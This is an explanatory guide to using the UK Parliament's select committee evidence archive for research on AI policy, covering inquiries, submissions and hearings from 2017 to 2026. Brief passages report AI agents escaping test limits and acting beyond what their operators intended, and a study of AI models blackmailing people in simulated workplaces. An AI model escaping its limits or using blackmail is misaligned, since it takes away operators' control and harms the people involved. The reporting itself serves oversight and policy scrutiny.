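# The UK Parliament's select committee evidence archive as a source on AI policy

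## What the archive holds and how evidence gets into it

A select committee is a cross-party group of members of the UK Parliament that investigates a subject or a government department and reports its findings. Most committees consist only of MPs from the Commons or only of peers from the Lords. Joint committees have both, such as the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers. The Commons system dates from 1979. The Liaison Committee, which is made up of the Commons committee chairs, is now reviewing the committees' core tasks. It announced the review in *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026).

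Committees cannot make the government do what they recommend, and much of their influence comes from the evidence they gather. They publish most of this evidence at committees.parliament.uk as written submissions, hearing transcripts and letters, along with their reports and the government's replies. The site has statements on AI from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, ministers, regulators and former laboratory staff. Companies choose the subject when they publish policy positions on their own websites, but in this archive they are responding to questions set by a committee.

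### One inquiry from start to finish

An inquiry is a committee's formal investigation of one subject. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) is a good example because it went through all the usual stages.

The inquiry into large language models began on 7 July 2023 with a call for evidence, the list of questions on which a committee invites submissions. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee announced it in *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023). Contributors had 60 days, until 5 September, to respond, according to the inquiry's own page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*. On 14 September the chair wrote to ten regulators, including the data protection, competition and medicines authorities, and all ten replied in October. The committee published the letters and replies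 together only on 15 November, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023), a dated listing of the inquiry's papers.

Hearings came next. Committees often pick witnesses from the people who sent submissions and use the written material to prepare questions, but they can invite anyone. In November 2023 the peers heard from Meta and Microsoft on the 14th, from four regulators and then Google DeepMind on the 21st, and from the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, on the 28th. That order let them question the minister about the companies' and regulators' evidence.

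The report appeared on 2 February 2024. The government is expected to respond within two months, but took three. Correspondence then continued until a letter to the science department's top civil servant on 29 October 2024, almost nine months after the report.

Other inquiries depart from this pattern. The Commons inquiry into the governance of AI opened on 20 October 2022 and produced an interim report in August 2023 and a final one in May 2024 (UK Parliament, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2022). The newest inquiry, into AI adoption, safety and governance, started in October 2026 with a hearing and no general call for evidence. Its committee plans to keep it open indefinitely and issue narrower calls as it goes (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published its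 first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks after the inquiry opened, alongside a call for evidence on a global AI safety convention. Because calls and reports appear throughout an inquiry like this, anyone waiting for one deadline and one final report will miss most of it.

A committee can also end an inquiry with only a letter, or by publishing only the evidence. Some hearings belong to no inquiry, and the site labels them "non-inquiry sessions" and gives them their own pages.

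### What a committee accepts and what it holds back

Anyone may send a submission. It becomes written evidence only if the committee accepts it, and acceptance does not guarantee publication. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (June 2022) contains the detailed rules for the Commons. UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee* (undated), a shorter guide for both Houses, is consistent with it on the main points.

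Submissions must be original. Contributors may cite published work but cannot submit an existing paper as evidence. On its page for an inquiry into AI in government, UK Parliament repeats the ban on material published elsewhere. In practice, people restate what they have already said. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises on ethics in public office, based its submission to the governance of AI inquiry on its own 2020 report, as it acknowledges in *CSPL submission to Science and Technology Committee inquiry on Governance of AI*. So a submission is often a summary of a longer document, which may have the data.

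Neither guide has a rule on submissions written with AI, and the Commons guide predates ChatGPT by five months. The closest requirement is in the guide for both Houses, which says contributors must be ready to confirm that the text truly represents their views, "even if others helped you write it". That wording would cover help from a chatbot about as well as help from a colleague, but it doesn't require contributors to disclose either, so readers cannot tell from the published text how much of it a model drafted.

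Committees reject some submissions, and accept others without publishing them, because they are very long, defamatory or needlessly offensive, or because they pursue a personal grievance. Committees also tend not to publish classified or commercially confidential material. This matters a good deal for AI, because such material includes details of unreleased models and security tests. When a committee cuts sensitive passages from a document, it notes this on the published version.

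Contributors can ask for anonymity or confidentiality, and the committee decides. Anonymous evidence is published without the author's name. Confidential evidence is not published, though members read it and may rely on it in their conclusions. A freedom of information request is unlikely to obtain it. The Freedom of Information Act covers the Commons but exempts material whose release would infringe the House's privileges, which include a committee's right to decide what it publishes. UK Parliament's *Privilege, confidentiality and FOI for select committees* explains this exemption, which the Speaker has to certify.

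Published evidence stays online permanently, and committees can rarely take it down. A company's 2023 view of regulation therefore remains on the site in its original wording, even if the company has since changed its position. Witnesses who need to correct a Commons transcript send a separate note, which the committee adds as a footnote or as another document, leaving the original answer in place.

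### Privilege and contempt

Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses from civil or criminal proceedings based on evidence they formally give to a committee. This protection may determine whether a former employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement gives evidence at all.

Parliamentary privilege covers what a witness says in a formal meeting and what the committee itself publishes, but not a later interview, a post on X, or an email, even if it repeats the testimony. If a contributor publishes a submission before the committee does, that version is not privileged, and the Commons asks contributors to get permission before publishing their evidence anywhere else. Anyone quoting a laboratory's statement should check which version they have, because the copies on the company's website and on Parliament's may differ in legal standing even where the words are identical.

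Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt, meaning an act that obstructs either House in its work. In the Commons, the Committee of Privileges can investigate. An honest mistake is not a contempt, nor is a confident forecast that turns out to be wrong. The rule therefore gives some reason to trust a witness's statement of fact, such as one about whether a company gave a government tester access to a model before release, but much less reason to trust a prediction or a promise.

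### Finding and citing an item

Every inquiry has a number in its web address, such as 6986 for governance of AI and 7827 for large language models. The title words after the number have no effect, so the number is the part to check when an old link looks wrong. For example, an address with 6986 followed by "large-language-models" still opens UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

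An inquiry page shows only the latest few items of each kind, with a "view all" link above them. UK Parliament's page for the large language models inquiry first shows three submissions, the top one from the science department with the reference LLM0120. Each reference combines a short code for the inquiry with a serial number; the code for the governance of AI inquiry is GAI. A committee may keep some submissions back, so the highest serial number may be greater than the number published. It is often quicker to find evidence through the end of the report, where the committee lists its witnesses and published submissions with links.

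Reports have paper numbers, prefixed HC for the Commons and HL for the Lords. The large language models report, for example, is HL Paper 54. Commons numbers restart each parliamentary session, so a citation also needs the session or year. A government response may have its own number and a title that doesn't identify it as a response. The reply to the interim report on the governance of AI, for instance, is the committee's "First Special Report", HC 248.

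Hearings are best cited by question number. Within an inquiry the numbering usually runs on from one hearing to the next, so the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's session with the Secretary of State on 13 December 2023 starts at Q756. Committees often publish a separate transcript for each panel of a hearing. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) covers only the second panel of 16 June, questions 114 to 126, so a reader who opens it alone might think the committee heard nobody else that day.

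A question number alone may not identify the evidence being cited, so a full citation gives the committee, the inquiry, the date of the hearing and the question. In *Guardrails for growth*, two footnotes on the same page both cite "Q6–7", but one refers to the inquiry that produced the report and the other to an April 2026 hearing for a different inquiry.

Transcripts come as html and pdf, and some also as docx. The html version is the easiest to search but has no fixed pages, which is another reason to cite by question. Lords and joint committees mark theirs "uncorrected" or "corrected", depending on whether witnesses have had the chance to fix small errors. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), a transcript from October 2025, is uncorrected, so anyone quoting it should look for a later version first.

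Parliament's data listings at api.parliament.uk give separate dates for a hearing and for the online publication of its transcript. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023) comes from a hearing on 22 February and was published on 24 February. The transcript of the 16 June 2026 hearing went online three days later, although its heading has an order to publish dated 16 June. The listing is therefore the better source for reconstructing who knew what, and when.

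The listings themselves can be incomplete or inconsistent. The listing for the governance of AI inquiry ends with the final report and omits the government's response, HC 591, which is on the inquiry page. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025) gives 25 July 2025 as the inquiry's opening date but includes a transcript dated 16 July.

### The main AI inquiries

The numbers in brackets are those in the web addresses.

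| Inquiry | Committee | Dates | Main papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | 2017–18 | HL Paper 100 (April 2018); follow-up, HL Paper 196 |
| Governance of AI (6986) | Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | October 2022 – May 2024 | HC 1769 (interim), HC 38 (final); responses HC 248 and HC 591 |
| Large language models (7827) | Lords Communications and Digital Committee | July 2023 – November 2024; report February 2024 | HL Paper 54; response May 2024 |
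| Human rights and the regulation of AI (9220) | Joint Committee on Human Rights | July 2025 – report September 2026 | Fourth Report of Session 2026–27 |
| AI, business and the future of the workforce | Commons Business and Trade Committee | Opened March 2026; hearings April to July | Transcripts, HC 125 |
| AI adoption, safety and governance (10013) | Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Opened October 2026 | HC 689 (November 2026) |

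Much AI evidence lies outside these six. For *AI and copyright* (2026), the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had earlier produced the large language models report, questioned two Secretaries of State. The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in banking and insurance in early 2025, which SCL, the technology lawyers' society, reported in *Treasury Committee calls for evidence about use of AI in financial services* (2025). The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry into AI in government is listed on the site under two numbers, with nearly the same text under each, so its papers are in two places.

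### Renamed committees and older evidence

Commons committees mostly shadow government departments, so when a prime minister rearranges the departments, the committees change too. This has affected AI more than most subjects. The Science and Technology Committee opened the governance of AI inquiry, then became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee after the government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. The committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) records that in July 2026, after Andy Burnham became Prime Minister, the government announced DSIT's abolition and divided its work between the Cabinet Office, an enlarged business department and the culture department.

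The committees followed in September. The Business and Trade Committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and the science committee went back to its earlier name, with an official remit over the Government Office for Science alone, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). One hearing that month has an event page under the science committee's old name, but its transcripts, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), are under the new one.

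Committees keep their numbers when their names change. The science committee has been 135 throughout and the business committee 365, so a search by number finds papers that a search by name would miss. The name can also mislead because the Lords has its own Science and Technology Committee, a separate body that also questions ministers about technology.

Under the new division of labour, both the science committee and the business committee hold AI papers. The science committee's papers include the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September 2026 from the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, to the AI minister about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits. The business committee opened its own safety inquiry five weeks later, so a search on AI safety in 2026 has to cover both committees.

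Material from the oldest inquiry in the table is harder to find. The Lords set up its AI committee for that one subject, and the committee ceased to exist once it had reported. The page for the later follow-up, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, refers readers to "the former Committee's webpage", on Parliament's older website, for the original report and the government's response. Another place to look for submissions is Parliament's written evidence database, which the University of York's *Giving written evidence to a select committee* recommends to researchers looking for examples. The 2018 report is at publications.parliament.uk.

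## Written submissions from AI companies, researchers and campaigners

The Lords inquiry into large language models has 119 published submissions. The committee lists them in an appendix to its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The numbering runs from LLM0001 to LLM0120 with one gap, at LLM0012. Sorted by author, they come out roughly like this:

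| Who wrote | Submissions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers, news groups, creators' unions and other rights holders | 28 | Financial Times, Getty Images, Society of Authors |
| Technology companies, investors and advisers | 24 | Microsoft, BT, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Universities, academics and research institutes | 21 | Alan Turing Institute, Epoch |
| Government, regulators and other public bodies | 20 | DSIT, Ofcom, Local Government Association |
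| Charities, think tanks and campaign groups | 11 | Full Fact, Sense about Science |
| Trade bodies outside the creative industries | 6 | Confederation of British Industry, Startup Coalition |
| Professional and standards bodies | 6 | Royal Academy of Engineering, British Standards Institution |
| Individuals | 3 | |

A few submitters could go in another row. RELX, an information business, might count as a technology company, but it sided with the publishers on copyright.

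These totals do not reliably show the balance of opinion, because people submit evidence when they have something at stake. Rights holders sent 28 submissions, while the companies that build or host the best-known models sent six (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Stability AI and Hugging Face). Anthropic sent nothing and had no witness at the hearings, although the committee named it among the laboratories with the most advanced models.

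Some of the public bodies probably wrote because the committee asked them to. Nine consecutive submissions, LLM0099 to LLM0107, are from regulators. They look like replies to the letters the chair sent to ten regulators in September 2023, with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority replying jointly. Three of these regulators had already made a submission, so they appear twice.

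The committee accepted submissions after its deadline of 5 September. Carnegie UK (2023), a foundation that works on digital regulation, began its submission (LLM0096) by apologising for being late, and OpenAI's submission arrived three months late.

Readers can also check references against the appendix before citing them. The report's footnotes give LLM0071 for both PRS for Music and the Ivors Academy, but the appendix lists the Ivors Academy as LLM0070.

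### OpenAI's four answers

OpenAI sent its submission, LLM0113, on 5 December 2023. It answers four questions that differ from those in the published call for evidence and probably come from the hearing on 21 November, which OpenAI missed a few days after its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the chair saying that day that she still expected evidence from the company. One of the four questions is whether there are "credible warning indicators" for the next generation of models, which a peer asked another developer at the hearing in almost the same words.

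Peers asked what would drive leaps in capability beyond the next three years. OpenAI's written submission described custom versions of ChatGPT, voice and image features and its business customers, but didn't say what would drive those leaps. Because the evidence was in writing, nobody could press OpenAI to answer that part of the question.

They also asked how likely a catastrophe was. OpenAI gave no likelihood or warning indicator, and instead listed its safety work, including testing before release, voluntary commitments made in July 2023 and a new team to write a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities. It conceded that the measurement of such risks was "still nascent", which comes close to admitting that reliable indicators did not exist yet.

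OpenAI wanted countries to coordinate rules that "incentivize AI safety". It supported more research into testing, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) by independent experts, but didn't say whether testing or red-teaming should be compulsory. In its report, the committee called it "naïve" to believe that voluntary agreements would be enough in the long term and recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

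The fourth answer, on copyright, made the argument for which the submission is best known:

1. OpenAI's models learn from publicly available information on the internet, from data it licenses, and from material that users and human trainers provide.
2. Copyright covers nearly everything people write or make, including forum posts and scraps of code.
3. Therefore "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials".
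4. Training only on public domain books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment, but the result would not meet people's needs.

OpenAI's answer is probably true, but it misses most of the rights holders' complaint. They objected to companies using their work without permission or payment, and copyrighted work can be used with both. A news article that OpenAI licenses is copyrighted, and so is a blog post whose author lets anyone reuse it. OpenAI's answer compares the whole internet with century-old books and leaves out a model trained only on text its developer had permission to use. This is partly because the committee asked about building models "without using copyrighted data". The Financial Times came closer to the dispute when it told the peers that developers had legal ways to get its content and had chosen not to use them.

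Researchers have since trained models on openly licensed text, an option that OpenAI left out. The Common Pile, released in 2025, is a collection of about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. Two models trained on it, each with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power but on unlicensed text. So a useful model does not need unlicensed text. These results do not disprove OpenAI's statement, though. It was about leading models, which were already well ahead of those small Llama models in 2023, and openly licensed text is usually still under copyright.

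OpenAI wrote that "copyright law does not forbid training", without saying which country's law it meant. In the UK, the copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. Microsoft argued that mining legally accessed public works did not infringe copyright, and Stability AI relied on the American doctrine of fair use.

The committee quoted OpenAI's claim alongside the rights holders' complaints, for which a single footnote cites 17 submissions. It concluded that the value of the models did not justify violating copyright law or its principles, and asked the government to publish its own view of the law. It did not decide who was right about the law or test whether OpenAI's claim was true. The quoted sentence is OpenAI's view, and the committee's own conclusions are in a separate numbered list at the end of the report.

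The South African technology site htxt.co.za also covered the submission, saying it contained "some interesting statements". The Lords committee returned to the dispute with a second report in March 2026. It found that UK copyright law was not outdated and blamed widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). It also wanted the UK to be a home for "licensing-based AI development", an option missing from OpenAI's answer, as reported in TVBEurope's *Gen AI 'clear and present danger' to UK creative industries*. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), written for a government consultation, gives the company's later position.

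### Open models and who benefits from them

The peers also had to deal with a dispute among the technology companies over open and closed models. Other people can download and modify open models, while developers of closed models offer access only through their own services. The committee preferred the term "open access" to "open source", in line with the definitions by Bean, Kirk and colleagues in *Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford—written evidence (LLM0074)*.

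Each company's position on open models fitted its business. Microsoft and Google wrote that they supported open technology in general but powerful open models needed more guardrails. Microsoft was backing OpenAI, whose best models were closed, and Google was building its own models into search and Gmail. In November 2023 Microsoft's witness went further and asked for a licensing regime covering the most capable models and the data centres that run them, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

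Meta, which let others download its Llama models, objected to licensing. Its witness, Rob Sherman, said companies as large as Meta and Microsoft could cope with it but smaller ones could not. He also said Meta's openness was "not only altruistic", since outside developers improved the models and people used Meta's platforms more when they had better tools for making content. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had made a similar point about Llama 2, saying "We're not a charity" in NPR's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence*.

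Stability AI, a smaller developer that releases its models openly, warned that weak competition policy had already produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". OpenUK (2024), which represents open technology businesses, asked for rules that distinguish between kinds of openness, much as traffic rules distinguish cars from lorries. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel". Getty Images, which sells pictures, was instead worried that open models might escape obligations that applied to everyone else.

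Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models, so it gains when more models are open. It asked regulators to protect open source and to consult open-source developers about exemptions. But it also set out drawbacks along the spectrum from fully closed to fully open models. The developers of a closed model may miss problems that outside experts would catch, it wrote, while a fully open model "can foster broader research but risks misuse".

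A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but claims that cut against the author's own business deserve more weight. Hugging Face's admission about misuse is one example. Sherman's statement that Meta could handle licensing is another, because Meta was not claiming that licensing would be a hardship for itself, though it would still gain if the rules did not cover its open releases. OpenAI's submission does not discuss open models, and none of its four questions was about them.

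The committee said that the arguments were "shaped in part by stakeholders' particular interests" and declined to back either side, but it did adopt some of the wording it heard. Stability AI had asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee recommended making "market competition an explicit policy objective". It omitted open innovation and added that the recommendation did not mean favouring open models over closed ones. It also asked that new rules not stifle low-risk open models.

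### The warning about regulatory capture

The same conflict lay behind the committee's warning about regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the companies they are meant to control. The committee said this could happen through lobbying, or because officials who lack technical knowledge come to depend on a small group of private experts. Either could lead to rules that cost large companies little and keep new competitors out. The committee thought this risk was "real and growing", partly because government needed outside expertise and partly because both camps had formed groups: the Frontier Model Forum of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM backed.

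The committee recommended that DSIT and the regulators measure how new policies affect competition, have outsiders challenge their thinking, train officials better and consult publicly on technical standards. It also looked at Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom the government had chosen to lead its AI taskforce, which later became AISI. Hogarth had invested in companies he would oversee. The committee found no suggestion that these investments had influenced policy, but it wanted people in such posts to confirm publicly within six months that they had dealt with any conflicts of interest.

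The warning about capture came partly from interested parties too. The committee said it had met "mounting concern" and cited one professor, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, along with OpenUK, Andreessen Horowitz and a company called NquiringMinds. OpenUK represents businesses that build on open technology, and Andreessen Horowitz was arguing against rules that would protect the largest companies. Their warning may well be right, but it isn't independent evidence that capture was happening.

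The peers also had interests, which they published in an appendix. Baroness Wheatcroft chaired the Financial Times's appointments and oversight committee and Lord Kamall was an unpaid adviser to the Startup Coalition, and both organisations sent submissions.

### Evidence from before ChatGPT

The Commons inquiry into the governance of AI has an older set of submissions. Its call for evidence closed on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so anyone who met the deadline wrote without having seen it. If they didn't mention chatbots, that is little evidence of what they later thought, and the date of a submission matters more here than in most inquiries.

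Some submissions rely on older research. In its 2023 *CSPL submission to Lords' Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry*, the Committee on Standards in Public Life reused its 2020 report. Its evidence to both inquiries therefore rests on research it finished before ChatGPT existed.

### Counting what the authors cite

Someone reading submissions one at a time can't easily tell whether companies support their claims less well than others do. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, measured this for the United States, where federal agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments on proposed rules. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, mass campaigns and unreadable files. They used a language model to extract the citations. In a test on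 documents they had marked up by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type.

Companies cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Compared with business comments of the same length, university comments had 2.4 times as many citations, civil society comments had 2.3 times as many, and trade association comments had 1.7 times as many. Trade associations also cited far more law and government material than individual companies did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

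The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Self-citation was common among all types of commenter, though just 38 of the 779, including charities and universities as well as companies, accounted for 55% of it. The paper's discussion section states that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but its own figures contradict this. Among citations to research articles, 40% of those from universities were to their own work, compared with 16% of those from businesses.

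Tran and colleagues conclude that their results give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information, at least through public comments alone. That seems fair, but counting citations doesn't show whether the sources were good or supported the claims. A comment with few citations can also be informative, because a company may know things about its own models that nobody has published.

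The Lords submissions are few enough to check by hand in the same way. OpenAI's submission links to six different pages, all on its own website, and none of the links are in its answer on copyright. Hugging Face also mentioned its own earlier responses to governments, but it referred the peers to a US government framework for managing AI risk as well.

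## Oral evidence: what witnesses say when questioned

In a hearing, members can ask again when a witness skips part of a question. At the Business and Trade Committee's session on 14 April 2026, Dame Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist who co-wrote a government-commissioned review of AI, said that China was "acting as the good guy" because the United States opposed all regulation. John Cooper asked what she meant. She said that China supported the UN's work on governing AI and released many of its models openly, then added that of course it was also using AI for military purposes. The committee numbered the remark Q3 and the explanation Q4, so anyone who cites only Q3 will misrepresent her.

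Witnesses also admit under questioning what they do not know. Alison Griffiths asked how to decide which AI products should be released, and Hall replied, "There is no quick answer to that, because we do not know yet." Witnesses can also challenge a question. When Joshua Reynolds cited a government study that found one in three UK AI leaders were considering moving abroad, Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, warned him to be careful about who the study counted as a leader. The figure appears in the transcript, but it was Reynolds who introduced it, not Lawrence.

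Members usually question witnesses in panels, so witnesses hear each other's answers. This is most useful when the witnesses are rivals, as Meta and Microsoft were over licensing in 2023, and less useful when they agree. Hall began by saying "I echo everything that Neil is saying" and later mentioned that the two had talked beforehand, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

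A witness who doesn't have a figure to hand can promise to write later. The letter then appears among the inquiry's correspondence or written evidence, and the transcript shows only the promise. When a witness refuses to answer, the transcript records the question and the refusal, and any further argument happens by letter. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) pursues one such dispute, over an unredacted report on Anthropic that the company had declined to share.

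### Corrections

Lords and joint committees correct the transcript itself, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights gives members and witnesses 14 days from receiving it to send corrections. Anyone quoting an uncorrected transcript should make clear that members and witnesses have not had the chance to correct it. Such transcripts can contain errors, as in the one of 29 October 2025, which gives Michael Birtwistle's employer as the "Ada Lovelace Foundation" instead of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

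The Commons only adds notes to its transcripts, so mistakes can remain in the text permanently. In April, for example, Lawrence's answer at Q9 referred to a "US-UK surplus deal", which was probably the Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025. For either House, the recording on parliamentlive.tv is the best way to check a doubtful phrase.

The two Houses also number questions differently. The Commons transcript of 8 November 2023 has 103 numbered questions for two witnesses. One was Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, who later took a post at Anthropic. The Lords session with Ian Hogarth two months earlier had 11 questions for four witnesses. Lords transcripts tend to group follow-up questions under one number, which can cover several pages, so a Lords citation should also name the speaker.

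### The hearing of 13 October 2026

The business committee called this hearing after a summer of incidents. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons on 7 September that AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended, in cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Two weeks later, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) announced the invitations and listed some likely questions, including whether the law should require safety tests before release and whether companies would accept compulsory incident reporting. The companies therefore had three weeks to prepare answers on those points, but much less time to prepare for the evidence of former laboratory staff, who appeared an hour before them.

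The witnesses, as listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), were:

| Start | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2pm | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Aengus Lynch (AI researcher), Steven Adler (Guidelight AI Standards), Geoffrey Irving (Resolution) |
| 3pm | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Rob Sherman (Meta) |
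| 4pm | Henry De Zoete (AISI), Cat Little (Cabinet Office), Alexandra Jones (business department) |

Kokotajlo and Adler had left OpenAI. Lynch was lead author on a 2025 Anthropic study of blackmail by AI models in simulated workplaces. Irving had been AISI's chief scientist.

The quotations from Kokotajlo and Adler below come from a press report and not from the transcript. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, published them at 3:49pm, while the companies were still giving evidence. The two men's claims rest on different kinds of knowledge:

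| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo felt "pressure to mince my words a bit" in public | His own experience |
| OpenAI stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published | His allegation about his former employer; the article does not identify the work |
| People at OpenAI resisted calling the technology "dangerous" | Adler's account of a company he left in late 2024 |
| An Anthropic employee considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity | Second-hand, from a former OpenAI researcher |
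| The industry's tolerance of risk is "catastrophically high" | Kokotajlo's judgement, which covers companies he had not worked for |
| OpenAI would not behave responsibly in creating superintelligence | Kokotajlo's prediction, and his reason for resigning |

The claims about pressure inside OpenAI are the most useful, because outsiders can't easily get this information and OpenAI could have answered them within the hour. Adler acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left, which makes his account more credible but less useful as a description of OpenAI in 2026. The five per cent figure is the weakest item in the table. It is one person's estimate, reported second-hand, and its meaning depends on whether the employee had a current model or a future one in mind.

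For the companies and officials, this account relies on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's news notice of 14 October, which is mostly in the words of its chair, Liam Byrne. The committee said it immediately put the former employees' evidence to the companies and also asked them how they work with AISI. Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". The notice doesn't attribute a position to any of the four companies, so readers can't tell from it which of them wanted compulsory testing, or whether that was what they disagreed about. Smith (2026) independently reported in *AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation* that all four had testified.

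Byrne also said the officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". If that is a fair summary, the admission was awkward for them, which is a reason to believe it. Civil servants appear before committees on behalf of ministers, so they can explain policy but can't announce a bill that ministers haven't agreed. The committee was therefore unlikely to get a firm commitment from this panel.

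### What the committee did with the evidence

The committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it on the 18th as HC 689. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety:

1. The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No law gives the government access to models for testing.
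3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government has no power to restrict or stop a deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights (its learned numbers) for anyone to copy.
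9. People harmed by AI have too few ways to get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee included two items on this list, compulsory incident reporting and testing before release, in the questions it published in September, before it heard from any of these witnesses. The hearing may have strengthened the case for both, but the committee didn't get the ideas from it.

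The committee thought no single measure would be enough and set out five that might be needed together: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. It wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

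The report's central claim is that frontier AI is advancing faster than the UK's ability to manage its risks. The footnote cites Q6–7, Q13, Q16 and Q23, which came early in the afternoon, so at least some of the support is from the panel of former insiders rather than the companies or AISI. Narayan's September statement had better evidence on speed. In tests that AISI published in May, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most recent models were well above that trend. Neither source measures how fast the UK's ability to manage the risks is growing.

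### Checking one footnote

The first paragraph of *Guardrails for growth* says that the UK "has the potential to become a global leader in exporting AI assurance". AI assurance means testing and evaluating AI products so that people know whether to trust them. The committee wrote that these exports could bring economic growth and give the UK more influence over how AI develops. The paragraph's footnote cites Q6–7 of the April hearing.

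Hall gave both answers. At Q6 she said that the assurance industry was "going to get very big" and that "we could lead" in it. She also called AISI the best institute of its kind in the world. At Q7 she said that the UK could become one of the real leaders in AI measurement through a new centre at the National Physical Laboratory. The footnote therefore supports the idea that the UK could lead, and loosely supports the idea that the industry could bring growth. Hall didn't mention exports, influence over future AI, or the "fast-growing start-up ecosystem" that the committee lists among the UK's advantages in either answer, so those points need other evidence, though they may be right.

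The remaining support is the opinion of one expert, Hall, who gave no figures and was speaking loosely. At Q7 she said of AI products that "there is no testing of it", just after praising an institute that tests AI models. She presumably meant that nobody was required to test them.

Her next answer, at Q8, fits poorly with the rest of the report. She said she was "one of the people who believe we still have time", because AI was not moving as quickly as the companies claimed. In the report's second paragraph, the committee argues nearly the opposite. AISI's test results, published the month after she spoke, are also evidence against her view of AI's speed, at least for cyber tasks. A committee can reasonably accept a witness's view on one subject and reject it on another, but nothing in the footnote shows that this happened.

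Another footnote on the same page cites "Q195–199" for the general claim that AI could bring the UK significant benefits, but it doesn't name the inquiry, so readers may look in the wrong hearing. The report's own inquiry had opened only four weeks before the committee agreed the report, and the Business and Trade Committee's transcript shows that the workforce inquiry's hearing of 8 July starts at Q195, with a question to Narayan. That hearing is therefore probably the source, which would mean that the evidence for AI's benefits comes from ministers.

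### Would the government legislate?

Ministers have faced this question under three prime ministers, and their answers need to be read alongside the policy of the day. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, who would follow a set of principles without new legislation at first. In August the Commons science committee asked for a bill in the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, but the November speech did not include one. Viscount Camrose answered for this policy of waiting before the Lords committee three weeks later, and Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, did so before the Commons committee on 13 December.

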